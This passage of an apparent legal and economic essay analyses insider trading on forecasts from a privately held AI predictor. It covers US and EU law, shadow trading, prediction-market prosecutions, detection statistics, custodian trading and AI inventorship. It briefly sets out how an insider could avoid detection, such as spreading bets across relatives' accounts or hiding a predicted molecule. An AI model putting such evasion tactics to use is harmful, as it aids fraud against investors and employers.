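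By the same reasoning, a forecast made from public data can be the custodian's confidential property. Chiarella's case also suggests that having inferred the information is no defence. He had to deduce the names of the target companies, but the Court gave that no weight and reversed his conviction because he owed the sellers no duty. Chief Justice Warren Burger, dissenting in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiarella v. United States*, focused on how the trader got the information. He wrote that market specialists may trade on nonpublic information that they have not "unlawfully converted for personal gain".

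No court has yet decided such a case about an AI's forecast. The employee's defence would be stronger if a public chatbot gave the same answer to anyone who asked, since a forecast that outsiders can easily get is hard to call nonpublic. It would also be stronger if the custodian let staff use outputs however they liked, because she would then have breached no duty of confidence.

### The European test

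The EU's Market Abuse Regulation of 2014 prohibits trading on inside information whether or not the trader deceived or betrayed anyone. Article 7 defines inside information as precise, nonpublic information that relates directly or indirectly to a company that has issued securities, or to a financial instrument, and that would probably significantly affect the price if made public. Article 8 defines insider dealing as using such information to buy or sell the instrument it concerns. It covers people who get the information through their work, and anyone else who knows or ought to know that it is inside information. Chiarella would probably have been guilty under this rule.

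Information about a future event can be precise if people may reasonably expect the event to happen and the information is specific enough to show how the event might affect the price. A prediction that a named trial has an 84% chance of failing seems to meet both conditions, but one that gives a 55% chance might not.

The employee's best defence is recital 28, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the regulation. Under it, research and estimates from publicly available data do not automatically count as inside information. They may count if the market routinely expects their publication and they help to set prices, or if they are the views of a recognised commentator or institution and may inform prices.

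A new and secret predictor fits neither description. If its forecasts came only from public data, the employee might be free to trade on them in Europe, though she could not legally do so in the United States. The EU rule is therefore broader about who can be an insider but may be narrower about this type of information. Once the predictor became famous and investors waited for its monthly forecasts of drug trials, an employee who traded the day before publication would probably be using inside information. Insiders gain most while investors still underestimate the predictor, and in Europe that could also be when they have the most legal freedom.

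The recital gives no such protection to forecasts that depend on the custodian's own unpublished experiments, because those data are not public. Recitals only help to interpret the articles, and a court would have to decide how far this one applies. The regulation covers instruments traded on EU markets wherever the trader is, so the employee could be in Montreal and still be subject to it.

### Shares in a related company

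The employee might buy shares in a rival whose drug would benefit from the failure, instead of trading the drug company's own shares. Lawyers call this shadow trading, and the SEC has taken one case of it to trial.

Matthew Panuwat was an executive at Medivation, an American maker of cancer drugs. After learning that another company was about to buy Medivation, he bought options on Incyte, which also made cancer drugs. The SEC sued him in 2021, and a jury found him liable in April 2024. In September 2024 the judge refused a new trial and fined him about $321,000 (Law360, *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Panuwat*), three times his profit.

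Carlton Fields' *SEC Cultivates Shadow Trading Theory* reports that the court had noted earlier in the case that the ban covers deception in trading "any security" and that information can be material to more than one company. The court thought Medivation and Incyte, as part of a small section of the drug industry, were connected closely enough for news about one to matter to the other. A failed trial would be less closely connected to the supplier of an ingredient for some future molecule. But the employee could ask the predictor directly how the supplier's shares would respond, and its answer would be information about the supplier.

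The main dispute in Panuwat's appeal is whether he had a duty not to trade in Incyte's securities. Medivation's policy told employees with inside information not to trade in its own securities or those of "another publicly traded company", including significant collaborators, customers, partners, suppliers and competitors. Panuwat argues that this list was complete and that Incyte was not on it, because the two companies made different drugs for different cancers. The trial judge read the list as examples because it followed the word "including".

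Three judges of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the case on June 11, 2026. They seemed divided, according to Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026). Judge Lawrence VanDyke called the SEC's reading of the policy a "stretch" and its argument "very fuzzy". Judge Jacqueline Nguyen thought the SEC might win even if one jury instruction was wrong, as long as some evidence showed that the companies were competitors. The judges also asked about a broader theory, under which Panuwat owed a duty simply because Medivation had entrusted him with the information. Judge VanDyke asked which should prevail if that duty conflicted with a written policy.

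The Ninth Circuit has not yet ruled on Panuwat's appeal. Akin Gump expects him to win a new trial at most. If he loses, the Ninth Circuit will be the first federal appeals court to accept the shadow-trading theory, according to The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading*.

The decision could matter a great deal to a predictor's custodian, because nearly everything its staff learn is about other companies. If the custodian copied Medivation's policy, many of those companies would be missing from the list. The maker of the failing drug, for instance, might never have been the custodian's customer, supplier or competitor. The employee could then argue, on Panuwat's reading, that the policy allowed her trade, but under the entrustment theory she would owe the duty regardless of which companies the policy listed.

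### Bets on events

The employee could also buy event contracts that pay out if the trial fails. The classical theory does not fit these contracts, because they have no shareholders whom an insider could betray. A Mondaq analysis of the recent cases therefore predicts that prosecutors will rely on the misappropriation theory.

Section 6(c)(1) of the Commodity Exchange Act forbids deceptive devices in connection with swaps, among other things. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, implemented this ban through Rule 180.1, whose wording closely follows the SEC's Rule 10b-5. The statute's definition of a swap includes a contract that depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". The failure of a late-stage drug trial should easily qualify, because it could halve the value of a small drug company,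 and a shareholder might buy a contract on that failure as insurance.

Event contracts greatly increase the number of facts that can be material. A predictor's estimate of a distant galaxy's age has no effect on any share price, but an employee could profit from it if a prediction market sold contracts on what astronomers would announce. Such a contract might not count as a swap, because the galaxy's age has no obvious economic consequence. Rule 180.1 might then not cover employees who trade on forecasts like this one, which are profitable only through a prediction market.

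Prosecutors can also charge wire fraud, which covers schemes to take property by deception over electronic communications. This charge can apply whether or not the contract is a swap, but the information has to be property. In the leading recent case, Nathaniel Chastain of OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, had bought items he knew the company would feature on its homepage. As Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026) explains, the federal appeals court in New York threw out his conviction on July 31, 2025. It held that confidential business information is property only if it has independent economic value to the business, much as a trade secret does.

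A company that sells access to its predictor could easily show that its forecasts have such value. A nonprofit that plans to give the forecasts away might find this harder. In that case, prosecutors would probably need the commodities charge, which does not require the information to be property. If the employee sold shares, prosecutors could use section 10(b) instead.

It is still unclear which event contracts are swaps. A US soldier is accused of betting on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and in late October 2026 Judge Garnett refused to dismiss the charges. According to Steptoe's *Are Geopolitical Event Contracts "Swaps"?* (2026), she left open until a later stage whether his contracts were swaps. But she rejected the argument that applying insider-trading principles to commodities creates a new crime without Congress. Tupikova (2026), in *DOJ Says the Green Beret's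 Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*, reports that prosecutors consider the contracts "inherently economic" and therefore swaps even under the test used by another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit.

Several states are suing prediction markets, arguing that they sell bets rather than swaps. In September 2026, CoinGeek's *Kalshi, Polymarket raise funds, US courts lower the boom* reported that the Ninth Circuit had rejected Kalshi's claim that it was not offering sports betting. If courts treated event contracts in general as gambling, Rule 180.1 would no longer apply to them, and federal prosecutors would rely more on wire fraud charges.

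Regulators have so far brought their cases under the existing rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading* describes a CFTC advisory asserting the agency's authority over the misuse of nonpublic information on prediction markets. In March 2026, the CFTC asked for public comments on event contracts, according to a second article on Mondaq. Agencies do this before they propose a rule. In late May, Congress was threatening its own crackdown.

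### OpenAI and Google

Employees of AI and technology companies have already come under suspicion for trades like these. In February 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets, including Polymarket. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, had told staff about the dismissal earlier in the year. The report, which Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes at length, called it the first confirmed dismissal of this kind at a large technology company. OpenAI has not identified the employee or the trades.

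The data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 other positions on events at OpenAI since March 2023 as suspicious, held by 60 cryptocurrency wallets. The bets were on the release dates of products such as GPT-5 and on whether Sam Altman would remain chief executive. Two days after OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return, made more than $16,000, and never placed another bet from it. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new wallets were used to bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome.

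These figures don't prove that anybody at OpenAI was trading. The company that flagged the bets chose them by features such as the wallet's age, its trading history and the size of the bet. An outsider with a good guess could have all of those features. One person could also have opened all 13 wallets. It would help to know how many new wallets bet just as heavily on the wrong outcome.

The Google case is much more detailed. On May 27, 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged Michele Spagnuolo, an Italian software engineer at Google who lives in Switzerland, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The CFTC sued him the same day. It was the first prediction-market insider-trading case against an employee of a public company, according to Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026). The claims below about his trades are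 all allegations that no court has yet tested.

Polymarket was selling contracts on who would appear in Google's Year in Search, its annual ranking of popular searches. Spagnuolo allegedly looked up the confidential rankings with an internal tool and placed bets shortly afterwards. Prosecutors say in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) that he risked $2,754,092 between October 15 and December 4, 2025, and made about $1.2 million, a return of roughly 44%.

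According to Sidley, the government says that Spagnuolo first bet on the rapper Kendrick Lamar as the most-searched person, then switched to the singer D4vd after Google's data changed. Fortune (2026) reported that D4vd's chances on Polymarket were near zero at the time. In this account, Spagnuolo checked an internal source again before the event and changed his bets to match, much as an insider might do with a predictor. Google's rankings were close to final, though, whereas a predictor would usually give only a probability.

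Prosecutors seem to have written the complaint with Chastain's case in mind. They describe the rankings as closely guarded and valuable to Google's advertising business, and say Google would lose advertising revenue and user engagement if they came out early. Sidley thinks the swap argument may be harder to make here than in the soldier's case, because a change of government in Venezuela could affect world oil prices, while the search rankings mainly affect Google's own revenue.

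On September 2, Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to WIRED's account, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). The lawyers argue that the contracts were ordinary bets, that the information had no commercial value to Google, and that the United States has no authority over an Italian in Zurich who used a foreign platform. They add that a definition of swaps broad enough to include his bets would also include a charity raffle. WIRED noted that Spagnuolo did not outright deny making money from Google's internal information.

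The charges carry a combined maximum of 50 years in prison, although a judge would decide any sentence. After his arrest in New York, a magistrate judge released him on a $2.25 million bond, and Google put him on leave.

### How the trades came to light

Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, where anyone can follow a wallet without knowing who owns it. Online observers suspected a Google insider as early as December 2025, according to *Google Engineer Charged In Polymarket Insider Trading Case* (Edelstein, 2026). The government alleges that Spagnuolo then removed the name "AlphaRaccoon" from his account. Polymarket says it flagged the trader and worked with the authorities. Sidley also notes that much of the complaint came from Google's own documents and staff, which prosecutors used to connect his searches with his bets.

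Kalshi looks for personal connections between traders and events. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) describes how Kalshi's investigators search social media and employment records, and match traders' names against lists of salaried campaign staff. The company opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and says it passed that number in the first quarter of 2026. These numbers show how hard Kalshi is looking, but not how many insiders it misses.

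The alleged Google trades were unusually easy to notice because one account bet millions of dollars on about 25 contracts, nearly all of them about one company, and was almost always right. A custodian's employee using a predictor could bet on a drug trial one week, an election the next and an earthquake after that. Kalshi's checks might find someone who worked for the drug company, but the custodian's employee would have no visible connection to any of these events.

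Her record of wins would also take longer to look suspicious. Suppose each contract costs *q* dollars, so that an ordinary trader wins with probability *q*, while she wins with probability *p*. After *n* bets she has typically won *np* of them, compared with an average of *nq* for an ordinary trader, whose total varies with a standard deviation of √(*nq*(1 − *q*)). Her record therefore stands *z* standard deviations above the average after about

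$$n \approx \frac{z^2\,q(1-q)}{(p-q)^2}$$

bets. A market with millions of accounts needs a high threshold to avoid accusing lucky people. At *z* = 5, luck alone would make only about one account in 3.5 million look guilty.

| Her true chance of winning | Price of the contract | Bets before she stands out |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 cents | 25 |
| 84% | 50 cents | 54 |
| 60% | 50 cents | 625 |
| 84% | 80 cents | 2,500 |

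An investigator who also looked at the size and timing of the employee's bets would need fewer of them. But the employee could divide 54 bets among six relatives so that none of the accounts reached the threshold. In the stock market, she could split a large sale into small orders, as Kyle's insider does. Someone with a remarkable record might also be honest. The Preseen developer who bet on Kalshi won far more than luck would explain, and nobody has accused him of having inside information.

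Investigators could learn more by comparing an employee's trades with the predictor's logs of her queries. One bet on a drug trial is weak evidence, but ten bets, each placed an hour after she had asked about the event in question, would be hard to explain. A market cannot make this comparison unless the custodian gives it the logs, and the custodian cannot see trades made through a relative's account. Sidley mentions that one leading platform announced in June 2026 that some users would have to verify their employer before trading in higher-risk markets. That could help if the platform monitored the custodian's staff in every market, since they might have an advantage in any of them.

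If the SEC does catch her, it can now recover her profit more easily. On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* that the agency doesn't have to prove that investors lost money, as Mondaq's *U.S. Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement For SEC Disgorgement* explains. Suppose she has to return a profit of *G* and also pay a fine of 3*G*, three times the profit as in Panuwat's case. If her chance of being caught is *c*, her average gain is

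$$G - 4cG$$

This is positive whenever *c* is below one in four. The threat of prison or of losing her job could still deter her when *c* is much lower, but a bigger fine will do little to deter trades that investigators almost never find.

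## Trading by the custodian itself and by governments

The employee who secretly bets against the drug company cheats the custodian, which owns the forecast. If the custodian makes the same bet for itself, it cheats nobody in the sense that US law usually requires, because it paid for the predictor and the forecast is its own. But the investors on the other side of the trade lose as much as they would have lost to the employee.

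### When the source agrees

The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this gap in O'Hagan's case for traders who get the source's permission and for those who only tell the source beforehand that they plan to trade, even though their trades may affect the market in the same way as forbidden ones. The Court called section 10(b) "only a partial antidote" to the problems it was meant to address.

Someone who tells the source of confidential information that they plan to trade on it does not deceive the source, even if the source objects. As the government's lawyer explained at the hearing, a person needs the owner's consent to use property in his care, but only has to disclose what he is doing to avoid deceiving the owner. Suppose one of the custodian's directors tells the board on Monday that she will sell the drug company's shares, and sells them on Tuesday over the board's objection. She has not violated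 section 10(b), but she may have breached her duty of loyalty under state law, and the custodian could ask a court for a remedy. Freeman (2007) observed in *Can Disclosure Set You Free?* that the misappropriation theory appears to give defendants this specific defence.

The state-law remedy helps little if the custodian doesn't want it. Directors could approve one another's trades, or the custodian could let its leaders trade on forecasts as part of their pay, and none of them would then be deceiving the custodian.

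The justices wrote that some investors will always know more than others, but they treated misappropriated information differently because an outsider cannot overcome it "with research or skill". By that reasoning, a custodian has earned its advantage, much as a hedge fund with good analysts has. The reasoning is less convincing if the custodian keeps the predictor to itself for safety reasons and nobody else can build an equal one. Other investors then could not catch up through research, even though nobody had stolen anything.

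### Where consent does not help

The custodian's consent is not enough if the information also came from somebody else. The justices noted that a trader who owes a duty to two parties, such as a law firm and its client, may still be liable if he tells only one of them that he plans to trade. Suppose the drug company, as a customer of the custodian, uploads unpublished laboratory results in confidence and asks how likely its trial is to succeed. If the custodian then secretly sells the company's shares, it deceives its customer, even if its own board approved the sale.

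A customer's question could be revealing even if the customer shares no data. A company that asks which molecules might replace its main drug probably has doubts about that drug. The custodian's duty to keep the question confidential would depend largely on its contract with the customer. A custodian could state in its terms of service that it may trade on what customers ask. This would probably remove the deception, but it might also drive many customers away.

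If the drug company hired the custodian as a consultant, the classical theory could also apply. Lawyers, accountants and consultants who work for a company can temporarily take on the same duties to its shareholders as its permanent insiders. The custodian would then owe a duty to the shareholders whose trades it was profiting from, and permission from the company's managers might not be enough.

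A separate SEC rule, Rule 14e-3(a), covers tender offers, which are public offers to buy a company's shares directly from its shareholders, usually to gain control of it. Once a bidder has taken a substantial step towards a tender offer, the rule restricts trading by others who have nonpublic information about it. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in O'Hagan's case even though prosecutors do not have to show that the trader breached a duty, according to FindLaw's summary of the decision. In the SEC's view, someone who authorizes another person's trade may also be liable.

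Suppose a large drug maker is already preparing a bid for a small rival and asks the predictor how well the two companies' research would fit together. If the custodian guesses the reason and buys the rival's shares, it risks breaking this rule even if every director approved. The purchase would probably be safe if the predictor had forecast the bid from public data before the bidder took any step towards it.

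Section 10(b) also forbids manipulation, including deception of people other than the source. A custodian could sell the drug company's shares and then publish a forecast that the trial has a 99% chance of failure, when the predictor's answer was 84%. That would deceive investors, whatever the custodian's board had agreed to. Publishing the true figure after selling would be much harder to prosecute, because it would deceive no one. Hirshleifer's speculator also trades before publishing true information when she buys claims and then announces the harvest. As the predictor became more famous, its published forecasts would move prices more, and the custodian could gain more by choosing when to publish them.

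Consent offers less protection under European law. Insider dealing under the Market Abuse Regulation does not require deception, so a board cannot make a trade lawful by approving it. Recital 28 might still protect a custodian whose forecast used only public data. If the forecast depended on the custodian's own unpublished experiments, a court would have to decide whether an organisation can be an insider about facts it discovered itself.

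### Whether to trade or sell access

A custodian that may lawfully trade on its forecasts must choose between trading on them and selling them. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, argued in March 2026 that financial markets would be the easiest place to make money fast from a superhuman AI. He wrote that the first lab to build one "would almost certainly keep it quiet for as long as they could". He said this "beats charging for API access", which means selling customers the right to query the system (quoted in gentic.news, *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret*, 2026).

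Forum writers, some of whom have worked in trading, have given a more detailed reason, which is that a trading advantage loses value as more people share it. If a custodian sells a forecast to several firms, the firms divide the profit, and competition between them reduces the total.

Kyle's model gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose *N* traders have the same forecast, which puts the share's value *d* dollars away from its price, and they all trade once without coordinating. Each of them trades *d*/((*N* + 1)*λ*) shares, so together they move the price *N*/(*N* + 1) of the way to the forecast. Their combined expected profit is

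$$\rho\,\sigma_v\,\sigma_u\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{N+1}$$

With one trader, this is the same as the earlier formula. Using the earlier example, in which a single insider expects to make $400,000, it gives these results:

| Traders with the forecast | How far the price moves towards it | Combined profit | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| 2 | 67% | $377,000 | $189,000 |
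| 10 | 91% | $230,000 | $23,000 |
| 100 | 99% | $79,000 | $790 |

No customer would pay more for the forecast than it expected to make from it, so the custodian could charge its customers at most their combined expected profit. Selling to a hundred firms would bring in at most a fifth of what the custodian could make as the only trader with the forecast. Selling to one firm could bring in almost as much as trading, and the buyer would supply the money and take the risk.

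This is a good argument for keeping one share-price forecast private, but a weaker one for keeping the whole predictor secret, because markets can absorb only so much trading. One forum writer estimates that trading firms earn about $200 billion a year from trading. To earn a tenth of that at $400,000 a trade, a custodian would need 50,000 trades a year, or about 200 every working day. Trades in larger markets would each earn more, but trading on that scale would be difficult to hide or to run with a few trusted people.

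The custodian's lead might also be short. The forum writers disagree about whether freely available models are six or twelve months behind the best ones. Either lead is long enough for a single bet on a drug trial, but to trade on a large scale the custodian would first have to hire traders, arrange brokers and raise money. One writer with trading experience thinks an AI company could build a trading firm within a year that makes at least $1 billion in profit. If so, a six-month lead could run out before the firm was ready, unless the custodian kept improving its predictor.

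The custodian also has reasons to sell access instead of using the predictions itself. One forum writer asked why shopping centre owners rent out their units instead of running the shops themselves. A predictor's owner may likewise know little about its customers' businesses. Most questions people would pay to ask are also unrelated to share prices. Advice on treating a rare infection, for example, is just as useful to a hospital if another hospital has already bought it, so the custodian earns more from such questions by having more customers.

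A custodian could combine these. It could sell access to an older version and trade on the newest, or sell answers about everything except listed companies. This seems more likely than the complete secrecy Mollick describes, since customers would help pay for the next predictor and investors would have a visible product to fund. Outsiders would also find the trading harder to notice, because the custodian would look like any other company that sells AI.

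A custodian that trades on its AI's predictions might lose customers if they found out. A drug company would hesitate to upload its data to an organisation that bets on drug trials, even if the custodian promised never to use the data. The U.S. Supreme Court made a similar point in O'Hagan's case. His lawyer suggested that O'Hagan could have taken his client's secret to Pillsbury in the hope of getting legal work, but the justices doubted that Pillsbury would want to hire a lawyer who had just betrayed a client. However, a custodian has little reason to worry about its reputation if it expects no one to discover its trades.

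Mollick's post is a guess about incentives and does not show that any lab has behaved this way. It also assumes that the owner mainly wants money. A nonprofit custodian would have other aims, though it might justify trading to itself as a way to fund them.

### A soldier's bets on a raid

If a government were the custodian, its finance ministry could sell the drug company's shares to benefit the public budget, and taxpayers would gain what investors lost. Like a private custodian, the ministry would deceive nobody by selling. But an official who traded for himself would be using information that belongs to the government, and US prosecutors have recently tested how far the law applies in such a case.

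Gannon Ken Van Dyke, the soldier accused of betting on Maduro's capture, was a master sergeant in the US Army's Special Forces and helped plan and carry out the raid of January 3, 2026. He had signed agreements to keep information about such operations confidential. According to the CFTC's complaint, he moved $35,000 from his bank to a cryptocurrency exchange on December 26. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. soldier charged with using classified intel to win $400K Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that he then bet on Polymarket that Maduro would soon lose power, placing most of the bets only hours before the raid.

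Prosecutors count 13 bets totalling about $33,034 and put his profit at about $409,881. Infobae's *La defensa del exmilitar acusado de apostar con información sobre la detención* (2026) reports that three days after the raid he allegedly asked Polymarket to close his account, claiming that he had lost access to its email address. If nearly all of his contracts paid out, he paid an average of about seven cents for each dollar he received. Other traders must have thought the raid very unlikely, which is why such a small stake could bring in so much.

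Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty to all five charges. In August, prosecutors said that he had profited from information he had promised to keep confidential, and that this theory of crime "is not new", according to ABC News' *Soldier charged over Polymarket trades seeks dismissal* (2026).

### Rules for government information

Two of the charges rely on section 4c(a) of the Commodity Exchange Act, which deals specifically with information from the US government. Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026) explains that section 4c(a)(3) forbids employees and agents of federal agencies to trade on nonpublic information they obtained through their positions, and that section 4c(a)(4)(C) applies to anyone who steals or misappropriates federal information and trades on it. The Mondaq analysis notes that section 4c(a) does not cover corporate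 information, so prosecutors could not use it against the Google engineer.

Suppose a US health agency runs the predictor, and an official there buys event contracts that pay out if the drug trial fails. The first provision seems to cover him even if he tells his superior, because, according to Legal 500, it does not depend on deception. That would close much of the consent gap for officials who trade for personal gain. The provision would not apply if the predictor belonged to a Canadian agency, because the information would not come from the US federal government.

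A private custodian might also run the predictor for the government under contract. It is unclear whether the contractor's staff would count as agents of the agency, but the second provision could apply to them even if they don't. The confidentiality agreements they sign could also create the duty that an ordinary misappropriation case requires. The CFTC can also sue the contractor if it supervised its staff so badly that it failed to act in good faith, or if it knowingly encouraged the trades. This gives the contractor a reason to keep logs and act on what it finds in them.

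### Whether a government secret is property

Wire fraud carries a maximum sentence of 20 years, twice the maximum for the commodities charges against Van Dyke. But a wire fraud charge requires property, and courts have struggled to decide when government information counts as property.

*United States v. Blaszczak* (2022) concerned advance information about how much Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, would pay for treatments. The federal appeals court in New York held that this information was "regulatory in character" and therefore not property. An agency's plan to change a payment rate is part of how it governs, even if a trader could profit greatly from knowing the new rate a day early.

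The same court had reached a different result in *United States v. Girard* (1979), a case about stolen government property, where it held that confidential information about a drug agency's informants was a "thing of value". Steptoe explains that the court distinguished *Girard* in *Blaszczak* on the ground that information about informants has inherent value to the government.

Before the ruling in Van Dyke's case, Mondaq's analysis had suggested that military secrets might not be property either, because they have no commercial value. Judge Margaret Garnett disagreed, writing that advance information about a raid "derives most of its value to the Government from its confidentiality" and comparing it with the information about informants. Van Dyke argued that, unlike the defendants in *Girard*, he had not passed the secret to anybody. The judge replied that this concerned how he had used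 the information, not who owned it.

On this reasoning, two forecasts from the same government predictor could have different legal status. If a health agency asks about the drug trial because it has to decide what Medicare will pay for the drug, the answer looks like the regulatory information in *Blaszczak*, and an official who profited from it might escape a wire fraud charge. That defence might fail for an official who profited from a defence ministry's forecast of whether an enemy's air defences will work, because that forecast is valuable mainly for being secret. This distinction is still uncertain, because Judge Garnett's decision is a pretrial ruling by one trial judge.

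Neither provision of section 4c(a) requires the information to be property, so prosecutors could charge the health official under either, though probably only if his contracts were swaps. If he sold the drug company's shares instead, prosecutors would have to rely on securities law and show that he had deceived the government.

### What the trial has to settle

Whether Van Dyke's own contracts were swaps is a question for his trial. His lawyers say he was gambling. Prosecutors reply that people who owned Venezuelan government debt or did business with the country's oil industry could have used the same contracts as insurance. At a hearing on October 7, 2026, Judge Garnett asked the defence to consider Venezuela's oil wealth. *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet* (Fisher, 2026) also reports that she saw the use of confidential information as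 the "core criminality" and the swap as "just part of it".

Another judge in the same court, Colleen McMahon, has since taken a narrow view of event contracts. In November, at an early stage of a civil case, she ruled that the sports contracts sold by a company called Novig were not swaps, because a game's result is not associated with an economic consequence of the kind the statute requires. The Block's *New York federal judge denies Novig's injunction bid* (2026) reports that one gaming lawyer counted ten rulings on sports contracts by federal courts in that region, all in favour of the states. Sports contracts are a poor guide to bets on drug trials, and bets on a change of government fall somewhere between the two.

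The defence also asked who the victim was and to whom Van Dyke would pay restitution. The people who sold him the contracts lost money, but under the misappropriation theory the victim is the government, which may not have lost any.

Prosecutors expect Van Dyke to argue that among military personnel, trading on secrets was common and not widely seen as wrong. The Straits Times' *Soldier claims military bets on secrets is common, US says* reports that prosecutors asked the judge on December 1 to exclude evidence about other soldiers unless it had influenced Van Dyke's thinking. The judge did not rule immediately, but said that other people's conduct was irrelevant unless Van Dyke could at least show that he knew of it and that someone had told him it was legal. The trial was due to start on December 7, 2026, and the CFTC's civil case is on hold until the criminal case ends.

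The case doesn't show how often officials make such trades, but it does show that a confidentiality agreement may not be enough to stop one, even when the penalty is years in prison. The government would also have had more to lose than the other traders did. In her October ruling, Judge Garnett cited reports that foreign adversaries study prediction markets for signs of what the United States is planning. An official who bets on a government predictor's forecast could likewise reveal it to a rival government, even if that government saw only a sudden, confident bet.

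## Patents and trade secrets on predicted discoveries

The forecast that the drug trial will fail loses its value once the trial's results are public, but the better molecule could bring in money for many years. A patent lasts 20 years from filing and lets its owner stop everyone else from making the molecule, including a chemist who finds it independently. If the molecule became a drug with sales of $5 billion a year, the peak that Novartis's chief executive had predicted for del-desiran, a 3% royalty would bring in $150 million a year. That is 375 times the $400,000 that an insider could expect from the share trade in the earlier example.

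### From a query to a patent

An employee asks the AI for molecules that would block both of a disease's biochemical pathways, and gets a thousand candidates, each with a probability of working. She could leave the best one out of her report and give it to her brother, who owns a small drug company. Stealing a trade secret is a US federal crime with a maximum sentence of ten years. But if nobody else has seen the list, others could discover the omission only by checking the query log.

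The custodian's chemists choose which of the AI's predicted candidates to pursue. A team leader who wanted one for himself could falsely mark it as too toxic, resign, and develop it in his next job. Patent law does not regulate this choice, so the custodian would have to rely on the leader's employment contract, his duty of loyalty and trade-secret law.

Testing usually brings in outsiders. In July 2026 Anthropic bought Mithril Medicine, a one-person biotech firm that used Claude to coordinate work at 11 outside laboratories. According to Infobae's *Anthropic entra a la medicina* (2026), Mithril's research on two rare muscular dystrophies became Anthropic's first in-house drug projects. The laboratories made antibodies, measured how well they bound to their targets, and ran tests on cells and mice. A custodian that worked this way would show its molecule to many people before it had a patent.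 It would need confidentiality agreements to stop the laboratories from using the molecule for their own purposes and to keep the sharing from counting as publication, which could make a patent impossible.

The custodian's lawyers have to name the inventors when they file a patent application. Each inventor declares that they believe they are an original inventor, and a deliberately false declaration can bring up to five years in prison. A director who had contributed nothing could still add his own name. If he also avoided signing over his share, he would appear to be a co-owner, and in the United States a co-owner can license a patent without asking the others.

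An examiner then checks whether the molecule is new, useful, not obvious and properly described. Examiners do not normally investigate where an idea came from, so the brother's application might well succeed. US law has a procedure, called derivation, for taking back an invention that an earlier applicant copied, but the challenger has to name an inventor of its own from whom that applicant got the idea. If the predictor produced the molecule and nobody at the custodian had conceived it, there may be no such person. The custodian could still sue the employee for theft of a trade secret and breach of contract.

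### Whether reading an answer is inventing

Stephen Thaler filed two US patent applications that named DABUS, an AI system he built, as the only inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for US patent cases, ruled against him. The Patent Act calls inventors "individuals", and the court found "no ambiguity" in the Act's requirement that they be human, according to Alston & Bird's *Patent Case Summaries August 10, 2022* (2022). The court left open how to decide who the inventor is when a person uses AI to help develop an invention, according to Dickinson Wright's *Using AI To Innovate* (2026).

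Inventorship depends on conception, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention in one's mind. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) quotes the courts' requirement of "a particular solution to the problem at hand". A general goal or research plan is not enough. The idea must also be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill in the field could carry it out without extensive research.

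The guidance replaced a February 2024 version, which had borrowed a test for deciding which members of a human team are joint inventors. Under that test, a person had to have contributed significantly to the invention, and merely recognising an AI's output as an invention would not necessarily make someone the inventor. The USPTO withdrew that version in November 2025, reasoning that an AI is not a person and so cannot be a joint inventor. When one person works with an AI, the test is now only whether that person conceived the invention. Rich and Borella (2025) point out that both versions rest on the same court decisions, and they attribute the change to a new administration that wants examiners to be more willing to grant patents.

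If the employee only reads the molecule's structure off the screen, she then has a complete and exact idea of the molecule in her mind, and any competent chemist could make it from her description. The USPTO compares AI to laboratory equipment and accepts that it may "generate ideas" and still be a tool. It also cites an 1853 case about Samuel Morse's telegraph, in which the Supreme Court held that an inventor may get information from books or conversations with experts.

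However, Morse put together the telegraph himself from what he learned. The employee supplied only a goal, a molecule that closes both routes, and the AI replied with the structure. If a human colleague had given her that structure, the colleague would be the inventor, and it is hard to see why she should become the inventor just because it came from a machine. Crowell & Moring's *AI And Inventorship In The U.S* (2026) advises businesses not to assume that someone who gives an AI a broad objective and adopts its solution is an inventor. The employee has probably not conceived anything, though the courts have yet to settle the question.

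A chemist might not have to add much to an AI's prediction to qualify as an inventor. If she changed the predicted molecule so that it dissolved better in blood, she would have a good claim to the changed version. US courts also hold that conceiving a new chemical requires knowing a way to make it, so she might count as an inventor if she worked out a difficult synthesis, but not if the predictor supplied that too. Choosing which molecules to test is weaker evidence of inventorship, because it takes judgement but is different from thinking of the molecules. At Mithril, for example, a team member rejected one of Claude's recommendations before Claude revised a plan to include 89 antibody designs.

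The European Patent Office's Legal Board of Appeal also ruled against Thaler in December 2021, holding that an inventor must be a person with legal capacity. Germany's highest civil court agreed in 2024 that an AI cannot be an inventor, but it let Thaler name himself as the inventor with a note that he had caused DABUS to generate the invention. The European Patent Office does not check whether an applicant has named the right person.

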